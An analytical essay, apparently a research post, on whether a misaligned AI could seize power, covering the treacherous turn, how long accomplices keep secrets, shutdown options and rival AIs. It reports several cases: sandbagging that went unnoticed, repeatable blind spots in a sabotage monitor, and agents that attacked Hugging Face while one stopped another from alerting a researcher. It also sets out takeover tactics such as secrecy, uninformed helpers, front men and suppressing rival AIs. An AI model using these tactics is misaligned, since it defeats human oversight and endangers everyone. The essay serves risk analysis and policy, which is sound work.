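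Lenin waited most of his adult life for a crisis that could bring him to power. An AI with no fixed lifespan could wait longer, though waiting is risky if other AIs are catching up. According to the post, AI itself is likely to provide a crisis, for instance through mass unemployment. Causing one deliberately seems less useful, because it is hard to control who benefits. The Depression helped bring Hitler to power in Germany and Franklin Roosevelt in the United States. An AI with candidates in many countries and parties would be more likely to have one positioned to benefit.

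### Slower, or impossible?

Most of these objections would slow a takeover without making it impossible. Steven Pinker's argument about speed is an example. In an exchange that Hanania quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Pinker to imagine Einstein thinking a thousand times faster. Pinker replied that a fixed increase in speed is of limited use when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. A plan with 30 yes-or-no choices has about a billion versions. In the time one planner takes to check them all, a planner 1,000 times as fast could check every version of a plan with only 40 choices. Pinker added that thinking can't replace experiments, and that the world produces data at its own pace. He also pointed out that Einstein's main idea about politics was that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself.

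Pinker was talking about science, but his point applies even more to politics, where an experiment may mean waiting for an election. Hanania called Pinker's argument a better version of his own. He thought an AI that could destroy humanity was still possible, but might arrive later as a result.

Narayanan expects AI to take decades to transform the economy, because companies have to reorganise around it and laws and habits have to change. Kapoor and Narayanan say that this delay doesn't protect us from misuse, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. An AI that wanted to govern could break into a bank without anyone's cooperation, but it couldn't run a country through its ministries until they relied on AI. It might only have to wait, because ministries may come to rely on AI for ordinary reasons.

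The efficient market limits how fast an AI could gain power if people need time to learn each new trick, and how much power it could gain if they always learn fast enough. Coughlin's decade on the air suggests that people can be slow to learn. If some problems are too hard for any mind, as Hanania claims, that would be a real barrier, but taking over a single country clearly isn't one of them, since people have done it many times.

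Taking over the whole world might be beyond human ability, because no human has ever done it. At its peak after the First World War, the British Empire had about a quarter of the world's land and people. Napoleon dominated most of continental Europe until an alliance of the other powers defeated him. Countries tend to work together when they fear a neighbour's growing power, so taking over one country can make the next harder to take.

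Some of the other reasons no one has ruled the world are human limitations. Alexander the Great died at 32, and his generals fought over his empire. Genghis Khan's descendants divided the empire he left them. Conquerors also had to rule distant provinces through governors who had ambitions of their own. An AI wouldn't die of disease, and it could govern every province through copies of itself if they really shared its goals. This history is therefore weaker evidence about what an AI could do than about what people could do, but it offers no precedent for the final stage of a takeover.

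Spain's conquests suggest that centralized states are easier to take over than divided ones. The Aztec and Inca empires each had one ruler and one capital, and they fell within a few years of the Spaniards' arrival. The Maya were divided into many small states, and the last of these held out until 1697, more than 170 years after the Aztec capital fell. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no central government to capture, kept most of their territory until the 1880s. The world today has nearly 200 governments and no single capital, so in this respect it is more like the Maya than the Aztecs. That would change if most of those governments came to depend on the same AI.

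## Would the plan have to stay hidden, and could it?

The alliance that defeated Napoleon formed because the other powers could see what he was doing. An AI might avoid provoking a similar alliance by keeping its aims secret. It would need secrecy most at the start, when people own its computers and can switch them off. Keeping dozens of human accomplices quiet for years would be hard, but the AI may not need many, and most of them wouldn't need to know the goal. If governments and companies already depended on the AI by the time they discovered its aims, they might find it very hard to get rid of.

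How much the AI has to hide depends on where it starts. The escaped AI in Mowshowitz's plan must hide its location and its spending, because anyone who rents it a server can cancel the contract. Agent-5 in Kastner's story works in the open and only has to hide whom it really serves, which leaves far fewer clues.

### The treacherous turn

The best-known argument that a hostile AI would conceal its aims is the "treacherous turn", which Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*. While an AI is weak, its developers can retrain it or switch it off, so it cooperates whatever its goals are. As it becomes more intelligent, it gets better at showing them what they hope to see. Once it is too strong to stop, it pursues its own goals without warning.

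Bostrom was criticising a plan to keep a new AI in a closed environment, watch it for a long time, and release it if it behaves well. But a hostile AI that wanted to get out would behave well too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI is hostile. If every hostile AI is patient enough to pass the test, the chance is still 10% after the AI passes. If half of them fail, it falls to about 5%.

An AI would presumably try to deceive people before it could do so well, so developers should catch some early attempts. Catching them helps only if the developers respond well. If they train the AI until they stop seeing deception, they may have made it honest or taught it to hide its deception better.

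Waiting is also dangerous for an AI, because developers often replace their models. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes an AI that considers it too risky to design its own successor, since it can't be sure the successor would share its goals. It flees instead, its developers find out, and several alarmed employees tell the public. If real AIs faced the same choice, some would probably act too early and fail, and people would get a warning.

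Nobody has seen a treacherous turn, but existing models already do some of the things it would require. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often tell tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that a recent model had sometimes underperformed without saying so, and that the company's monitoring had mostly missed this. Hiding a plan for years is much harder than quietly doing poor work, but developers can't assume they would notice such a plan.

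According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic tested its automated monitoring for sabotage by running it ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight of them every time. It therefore had blind spots, which an AI could use repeatedly if it learned where they were. If each check had an even chance of missing an attack, the monitoring would probably have caught all 40 at least once. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the figures don't measure how much ordinary misbehaviour gets through.

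### How long would accomplices keep quiet?

Human accomplices can confess, boast or make mistakes. Suppose each of N accomplices has a probability p of exposing the plot in any one year, independently of the others. The chance that the plot stays secret for t years is then:

(1 − p)^(N × t)

If each accomplice independently has a 1% chance per year of revealing the plan, 50 accomplices have about a 22% chance of all staying silent for three years (0.99¹⁵⁰), and five have about an 86% chance (0.99¹⁵).

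The 1% is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the real figure from three secrets that insiders eventually exposed. These were the mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; faulty forensic work at the FBI; and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated for decades after penicillin had become available. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and used this to calculate a yearly risk of exposure per person. His estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to 245 in a million, far below 1%.

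The table uses the simple formula above to show how likely a plot is to stay secret for three years.

| Accomplices | 1% a year each | Grimes's highest rate | Grimes's lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 22% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 500 | almost zero | 69% | 99.4% |

At Grimes's leak rates, an AI with 50 accomplices would run little risk of one of them exposing the plan. Grimes was arguing against theories such as the faked Moon landing, which would have needed hundreds of thousands of people to keep quiet. Even at his lowest rate, a group of more than about 2,500 would have at least a 5% chance of exposure within five years.

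We have good reasons to distrust these rates. Grimes didn't know how many people had been in on each secret, so he used deliberately high numbers, such as all 30,000 employees of the NSA. If only 300 of them knew about the surveillance, the risk per person was about 100 times higher, or roughly 0.04% a year. His choice of cases biases the rates upward because, as The Correspondent's *How long does it take for a conspiracy to come out* points out, we only know about the conspiracies that came out. Grimes accepts that this may make his rates too high, but thinks his high head counts more than offset it. The Tuskegee study is also an odd example of a secret, because its researchers published their results in medical journals for decades.

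The mathematics drew complaints too. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* agreed that bigger conspiracies are harder to keep secret, but said that a very basic error threw off the whole model. Some of Grimes's graphs mistakenly showed the chance that a conspiracy had already failed going down as its members died, although a secret can't become unexposed. He fixed this in a *Correction* (2016) and said his conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

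The corrected formula, which Grimes used again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, still treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were the average number of leaks, so that average can never be more than one a year. By this formula, a conspiracy of the entire human race would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. For 50 people at Grimes's low leak rates, the flaw makes only a tiny difference.

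The model leaves out a bigger problem for a plotter, which is that outsiders can discover the plot, and this can also make insiders talk. In June 1972 a night guard at the Watergate building in Washington noticed tape on a door latch, and police arrested five men who had broken into the Democratic Party's offices. Nine months later one of the burglars, facing a long prison sentence, told the judge that witnesses had lied at the trial. People who have kept quiet for years may start talking within weeks of the first arrest.

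AI accomplices may be less likely than human ones to reveal the plan. None of the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to warn a human. If each had had an independent 1% chance of doing so, there would have been a less than 0.1% chance that all 700 stayed silent. But copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so their silence is much weaker evidence than silence from 700 different people would be.

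### Helpers who don't know the plan

People can't reveal a plan they don't know about, and Grimes agrees that only those who understand the deception count as conspirators. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people to build the atomic bomb, and most of them had no idea what they were making. At Oak Ridge, young women turned dials to keep needles in the right place, and learned only after the bombing of Hiroshima that they had been enriching uranium. The project stayed secret from Germany and Japan, but the Soviet Union found out early because Klaus Fuchs and a few others who did understand the work were spying for it.

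The Manhattan Project couldn't do without physicists like Fuchs. An AI could do the thinking itself, so perhaps no human would need to know the whole plan. It could give each helper a cover story, and people will do extraordinary things if they believe one. In 2017, two women killed the half-brother of North Korea's ruler at an airport in Malaysia by wiping a nerve agent on his face. Both said they thought they were playing a prank for a television show, and Malaysia eventually freed them. Several North Korean suspects left Malaysia on the day of the killing.

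Even if nobody talked, the AI's activities would leave traces. Eliot Spitzer resigned as governor of New York in 2008 after banks reported suspicious transfers from his accounts. Investigators thought he might be taking bribes, but discovered that he was paying for prostitutes. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who was helping to run the computers at a laboratory in California, looked into a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts for computer time and found a hacker in Germany who was selling what he found on American military computers to the KGB. An AI running many copies of itself would use far more computer time than the hacker did.

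Investigators can detect fake accounts that post similar things at similar times, as the network that promoted Georgescu in Romania apparently did. An AI could word every message differently and spread its payments over hundreds of ordinary-looking companies. Each message or payment might then have an innocent explanation, and investigators would have to notice that they were connected. AI can help them do this by searching hundreds of millions of records, provided it isn't the AI they are trying to find.

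People who notice an attack may still blame the wrong party for it. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. They learned only after about a week of game time that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. RAND's *Infinite Potential* concluded that officials would need to know who was responsible to shape an international response. In a real crisis, a week of blaming a rival country could start a war with it, or at least rule out cooperation.

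### Would people unite against a discovered AI?

Mowshowitz thinks secrecy matters much less than most people suppose. He expects people who found out about the AI to argue over it instead of shutting it down. Suppose everyone knows that a superintelligence is loose on the internet. It is getting richer and behaving strangely, but it also does a growing share of the world's useful work. Some people would demand a shutdown, while others would see no danger or would be making money from it. The AI would join the debate through people it had paid or persuaded. A company or country that gave it up alone would fall behind its competitors.

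Exposure doesn't always stop human plotters either. Lenin's uprising succeeded although a colleague had objected to it in print beforehand.

The campaign to save GPT-4o shows that some people will defend an AI because they are fond of it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users who thought of the old model as a friend or even a partner protested, and within days OpenAI gave it back to paying customers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Thousands signed petitions, but OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

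OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for an extra six months, even though as far as anyone knows the model did nothing to organise its supporters. A superintelligence could organise its supporters very well. But OpenAI did eventually remove GPT-4o, which some customers loved. Removing it cost the company little, and it might have hesitated much longer over a model that brought in most of its income.

The break-ins of summer 2026 are a better test of Mowshowitz's prediction, because they frightened people. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let homeland security officials order companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Less than two weeks later,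 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies asked the government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

The public was worried too. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll in which 64% of Americans held that view. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But more people wanted to slow AI development than to stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47% wanted AI companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference.

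Four months after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, it was still in committee, and it might not cover the attack that prompted it. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and leaves out incidents during structured tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might also not cover an AI plotting inside its developer's offices, as in Kastner's story. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, more than twice as long as OpenAI's agents took to organise their attack. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, which would hurt most companies but might not deter one that expected to control the world's most powerful technology.

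Stronger proposals have made no more progress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it has not become law. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. His position resembles the failure to act together that Mowshowitz predicted.

One leading company did slow down by itself. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days.

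These events look more like growing resistance than paralysis, though the resistance hasn't achieved much yet. Four months is a short time to pass a law, and people in 2026 were deciding how carefully to build the next AI after attacks that did limited damage, not whether to switch off one that they knew was trying to take over. Mowshowitz's prediction concerns an AI that has already made itself useful to millions of people, and that situation hasn't arisen.

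The first months of the Covid-19 pandemic give a better idea of how governments behave in an emergency that nearly everyone recognises. By early April 2020 they had told about half the world's people to stay at home, at enormous cost. Frightened governments can therefore take drastic action within weeks. But they acted at different times, and most waited until the virus was already spreading in their own countries. An AI with money could also hire lobbyists to oppose action against it, which the virus could not do.

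### Could people switch it off?

Even a united public would need a way to shut the AI down, which is fairly simple while the AI runs only in its developer's data centre. Axios reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

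An AI with copies all over the internet would be far harder to stop. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers three drastic measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice against such an AI.

The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings might protect many of the computers inside them, but the power grids that people need could fail. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

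Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together. But the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and traffic can usually take another route. The United States might be able to disable the central directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run it have their headquarters there. Most look-ups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could store the addresses it needed. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt down its copies without using the internet themselves.

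The third measure is to fight the AI with other software. One program could copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another could search for the AI's copies and delete them, running on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to use whatever machines it could find. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, but nobody has built them. A search program with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might also escape human control.

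Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't stop such an AI reliably, so governments should plan joint responses in advance and, above all, prevent the situation from arising. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed one form of preparation, which is to make advanced chips that won't run without a valid licence. This could cut off an escaped AI's computing power, but only if the countries with access to such chips cooperated and the AI couldn't get around the licence requirement.

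The paper supports Mowshowitz's claim that a late shutdown would fail, but it assumes a very advanced takeover. In Vermeer's scenario, the rogue AI has already spread around the world, or is about to, and can survive without human maintenance. The paper also leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which people would presumably try first against an AI that had just escaped.

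A partial shutdown can also help. Suppose 100 companies host copies of the AI, and each has an independent 95% chance of cutting them off. The chance that all 100 do so is less than 1% (0.95¹⁰⁰), so the AI almost certainly survives somewhere. But on average it loses 95% of its computers and any income they were earning. It would then have to rebuild while people were looking for it, and would need hosts and helpers who hadn't heard the news or didn't care.

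### When would exposure come too late?

While the AI exists only on its developer's computers, exposure would almost certainly end the plan. The developer could stop every copy at once, and even the attack by OpenAI's agents collapsed when only some of them stopped. But the developer would have to believe the evidence and act on it, and a CEO who thought the AI was working for him might not.

An AI that has escaped but still depends on rented servers and paid helpers could survive exposure, though it would lose most of what it had built. It would also find it harder to stay hidden as it grew. An AI that started with five knowing accomplices and doubled their number each year would have 80 in the fifth year. If each accomplice had a 1% chance per year of exposing the plan, it would have about a 21% chance of staying secret for all five years. Mowshowitz's plan relies on repeated growth, so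 the AI would have to grow mainly through helpers who didn't know the plan, or become hard to remove before someone talked.

Exposure would be much less dangerous to the AI once powerful people stood to lose from its removal. If a president owed his position to the AI, or a ministry couldn't pay pensions without it, exposing its plan would start a political fight that it might win. The president could use the police and the courts against whoever had exposed it. Maduro survived the evidence of election fraud in Venezuela with the courts and the army behind him. Once machines ran the power stations and made up most of the army, what people knew would hardly matter, because they could no longer stop the AI by refusing to work or fight for it.

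An AI like Agent-5 could get that far without having to escape, steal a computer or recruit a human who knew its aims. It would do its job openly, and people would make it harder to remove each time they gave it more work. Financial records and informers would be little use against it. To expose it in time, someone would have to discover its aims, and nobody can yet do that reliably.

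## Would rival AIs, rival states or the need for human workers stop it?

People may be unable to tell what an AI like Agent-5 wants, but another AI might be able to. A rival of similar ability could trace the payments, spot the forged evidence and warn the officials involved. Even a rival that wanted power for itself would have a selfish reason to do this. Rivals are probably the most serious obstacle to the plan, although they wouldn't necessarily protect humans. The need for human workers gives an AI a strong reason not to kill everyone, but it doesn't rule out a takeover, since rulers have always needed the workers they ruled.

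### Why the plan depends on the fourth step

Mowshowitz thinks the fourth step of his plan, preventing other superintelligences from existing, matters most, and he admits that he more or less sneaked it into the list. An AI with no equal can take its time over the other nine steps, but those steps don't explain how it would win what he calls a "fair fight" against another superintelligence.

If a politician's AI adviser accused a trusted human adviser of disloyalty, and all the supporting evidence came from that same AI, a second AI from another company might notice the single source within minutes. The second AI could also offer the first AI's helpers more money, or tell a bank which of its customers are fake identities.

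Mowshowitz's rules make this step harder because they stop the AI from getting smarter while human companies continue ordinary research. Its lead in intelligence can therefore only shrink. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the AI has about three months to stop every company that could match it. Winning an election or rewriting a constitution takes much longer, so the AI would need a quicker method, such as sabotaging other companies' training runs or frightening governments into halting them.

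The AI might even support a ban on superintelligence. If it already existed and had stayed hidden, a ban that every country passed and enforced would complete its fourth step for it. This is a reason to pass the ban before such an AI exists.

### What would give one AI a decisive advantage?

A lead is decisive only if its holder can use it to stop the others before they catch up or strike first. How much a lead of a few months matters therefore depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose, for simplicity, that ability is a single number. If it doubles every year, an AI with a three-month lead is about 19% ahead of its rival (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19). If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the AI eight times as capable as its rival (2³).

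Even a long lead in a decisive technology doesn't automatically bring control. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't take over the world. It had few bombs at first, Soviet spies were copying the design, and most American leaders didn't want to conquer the world. An AI that wanted power wouldn't share that reluctance, but it would still have to use its technical lead to make people obey it.

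### How close together are the developers?

The leading American AI companies' best models are very close in ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. In late November 2026, the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at about 174 on this index (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*). A month earlier, Google's best model had been closer to the top than at any time since February, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

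Different companies also lead in different fields. Jaeho Lee found that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead at writing software (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). None of these public models is a superintelligence. When Epoch gave six of them tasks from its own office, none met its standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

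Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. The best of them are Chinese.

| Models | Lag behind the best public models | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |
| Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo | 177 days | 3 December 2026 |
| Best open-weight model at cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
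| Open-weight models, on average | 4 months | early 2026 |
| Chinese models, on average | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | 2023 to 2025 |

The first two figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the third from Mantell and Stewart, and the averages from Epoch AI.

Other measures give different answers. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 said the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today (2026)). It also said the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas by Epoch AI's measure every leading model from 2023 to late 2025 was American. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was released in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, ahead of three leading American models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi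 K3.1 Pro*).

Open models may be further behind closed ones than tests with public questions suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions. Models may do better on public questions because those questions, or similar ones, were in their training data. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical gap at 6 to 18 months.

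All these figures describe public models, and the most capable AIs are not public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article by Mills (2026), draws on more than two dozen sources who discussed unreleased models and the debates over them. Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than those they sell. A bank or ministry that defends itself with a public model may therefore be much further behind a hostile AI than the table suggests.

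Outsiders can't easily tell which company's private models are ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures for how well their models predict text, but as Parekh points out, each company measures this on its own data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns to solve scientific problems and write code.

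If superintelligence came out of this field, it would probably have near-equals within months. A lead of months might still be enough for the first one to outpace its rivals if progress became fast enough, and there are signs that progress has sped up. Since September 2024 the best models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or under 5 points every four months. But in early 2026 open-weight models were four months and 8 points behind the best models, so the leaders had apparently been improving faster than usual. By Parekh's reading of OpenAI's chart, the company's text-prediction score improved about five times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years combined.

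The outside world may limit this acceleration, as Narayanan suggests in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra. An AI that drives cars or books travel has to learn from mistakes made in real conditions. This takes time, and people may not volunteer as test subjects. The need for real-world practice would slow an AI more in learning to govern than in learning mathematics.

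A deliberate slowdown could bring the competitors even closer together. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models' abilities, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor the models well enough. If the leaders waited at a limit, their followers would catch up, and no single AI would be far ahead. But a company that ignored the limit could take the lead, and it might be less cautious than the others.

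### Can defenders use AI too?

Leading AI companies hope that once AIs can do most AI research, they can move much of that labour from making models more capable to protecting against the dangers of AI, according to a summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra. This could work very well if the AIs were trustworthy. But if one of them was plotting a takeover, it would be in charge of detecting its own plot, so the companies would want to use several unrelated models.

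Defenders also need time to put their defences in place, and attackers can strike before they finish. In October 2026 an open-weight model called GLM 5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

The Firefox attacks also show a problem for an AI trying to take over. GLM 5.3 could do damage even though it was not the most capable model in the world. A leading AI would have to defend its own computers against weaker AIs, and it couldn't stop anyone from running a model already on thousands of hard drives.

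### Would rivals fight each other or divide the world?

Rivals don't always protect the people caught between them. Prussia fought both Austria and Russia in the Seven Years' War. Nine years after the war ended, each of the three took a piece of Poland, and by 1795 they had divided up the rest. Poland did not become independent again until 1918.

Superintelligent AIs with different goals could make a similar bargain. A fight between them would destroy things that all of them wanted, and might alert humans who could still switch them off. Each might therefore prefer an agreed share of the world to a gamble on the whole of it. They might also be better than governments at keeping agreements, if they could inspect one another's programs.

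But each AI would first have to find partners without knowing what they wanted. If it approached an AI that was loyal to humans, or that hoped to be rewarded for reporting it, it would reveal its plans. Each AI's share would also shrink as the group grew. In a plot by five equal AIs with a 50% chance of success, each would get a tenth of the prize on average. An AI that was already doing well might prefer to report the others, especially if humans had promised it a worthwhile reward and it believed them.

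The best evidence on collusion between AIs is the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents cooperated, although one stopped another from emailing a researcher. But all the agents belonged to one company and were trying to pass similar exercises. The attack is therefore weak evidence about whether a Chinese AI and an American one, trained by competitors for different purposes, would trust each other enough to plot together.

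A government could also remove the competition by itself, as the United States does in Kastner's story when it merges its AI projects. Officials might have sensible reasons for a merger, such as better security or less pressure to cut corners. OpenAI's and Anthropic's AIs are level, but if all the American companies merged and used one model, its nearest public rival would be Chinese and about three months behind. The American government would also lose its best source of a second opinion.

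### Would other countries stop it?

An AI that ruled one country would still face all the others. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a LessWrong post, describes a scenario in which an AI takes over a single country and builds a robot workforce there before attacking other countries. The author doubts that it could take every country at once, because each would need a different method. In North Korea, the AI might only need to act as a secret adviser, while in the United States it would need an elected front man. During the pause after the first takeover, other AIs could take other countries, and the world might be divided between two or more AIs.

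Nuclear weapons would make such a division hard to undo, because they deter invasion in both directions. North Korea is poor and widely disliked, but nobody has invaded it since it got nuclear weapons. An AI that controlled a country like this would have ended human control there, but it would still be far from ruling the world.

Other states could also attack an AI project before it succeeded. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that countries deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The attacks would start with hacking and could escalate to bombing data centres. According to the LessWrong post, an AI depends on a few large sites, which airstrikes, sabotage or a power cut could disable.

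But states can only punish what they recognise. A country run through a front man would look to foreign governments like one with an unusually capable president. The robot workforce would be harder to explain. According to the post, it would have to grow roughly as large as the whole world economy, and the country would be most exposed to attack while it grew. The author guesses that building it might take about a year. That seems far too short for conventional factories and mines, and a longer build would give other countries more time to notice. Even if they did notice, they might hesitate to bomb a nuclear power for building large numbers of robots.

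### How long would an AI need human workers?

If everyone died tomorrow, AI would stop soon afterwards. Power stations would run out of fuel or break down, chips would wear out, and nobody would make new ones. To survive, an AI would have to replace human workers before it killed them. Until then, it would have to avoid angering them so much that they stopped working.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 exchange in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI with enough factories, mines and robots to keep growing its own population without any human work, physical or mental. She thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening.

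Much of the disagreement is about robots. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying, even if it works well until then.

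Lee also expects cheap specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs, with a person to carry parts or fix breakdowns. Companies would then have little reason to automate the rest. Reporting on robots has made him cautious. Six years before the exchange, he wrote about small delivery robots that seemed ready to be everywhere. Their maker has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Stanford's AI Index, as Caixin Global (2026) summarised it, put the success rate of robots on real-world tasks at 12%.

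The number of robots matters as well. If factories made 10,000 good robots this year and doubled production every year, there would be about 20 million after ten more years, assuming none broke. That would be plenty if an AI civilisation needed a few million, the scale Cotra has in mind. If it needed the 100 million or a billion that Lee talks of, production would have to keep doubling for several more years. Lee also worries about repairs, because rising production would help much less if the robots kept breaking down.

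The other main dispute is over knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know how to keep some particular machine working. Cotra replies that chip companies would profit from training AIs to do these jobs, so the AIs might learn what the workers know before the workers were gone. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

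Cotra's replies seem more convincing for chip factories, where demand is enormous, than for the thousands of obscure suppliers behind them. She expects general-purpose robots to do the suppliers' work, so the argument again depends on how soon such robots will exist. She also thinks a superintelligence might skip robots and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, but Mowshowitz's rules exclude that kind of technology.

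### Ruling people instead of replacing them

An AI's need for human workers would protect people from extinction much more than from takeover. Rulers have always depended on their subjects to grow food and fight wars, and have usually managed to rule them anyway. The LessWrong post accepts that an AI without robots could become the world's only ruler by enslaving people. An AI that ruled through a front man might not need to enslave anyone, because most people would keep going to work.

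Lee is more sceptical about an AI that tries to build its own army. In a reply to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he imagined a rogue AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. It would need permits for its factories, and local officials would want to meet the person in charge. Its employees would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. These are good objections to a secret robot army, but they don't apply to an AI that already controls the government, because the government issues the permits and would receive the employees' reports.

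One of Lee's readers argued that an AI doesn't need loyal accomplices if it can take over systems that people already obey. Warehouse workers pack the items a computer lists, and drivers follow the route on the screen. In the Asterisk exchange, Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving instructions to people who wore cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

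If Cotra's forecast is right, one capable front man might last until machines could replace human workers. The AI would have to govern people for longer if Lee's is right, and might need several front men in succession. Each change of leader would give humans a chance to take back control.

### What bargaining power would people keep?

Soldiers can refuse to fight and workers can refuse to keep the power on, but being needed doesn't by itself make people powerful. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, workers were scarce everywhere. In England, wages rose despite laws to hold them down, and serfdom gradually died out. In much of eastern Europe, landlords dealt with the shortage over the following centuries by forbidding peasants to leave. Peasants there were just as necessary, but their lords were better able to stop them from using that to bargain.

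To end an AI's rule by going on strike, people would have to know who was ruling them, agree on what they wanted and hold out longer than the AI could. Cutting the power would shut the AI down at once, but also hospitals and water pumps. The strikers would then have to keep control of the computers, because someone could switch the AI back on.

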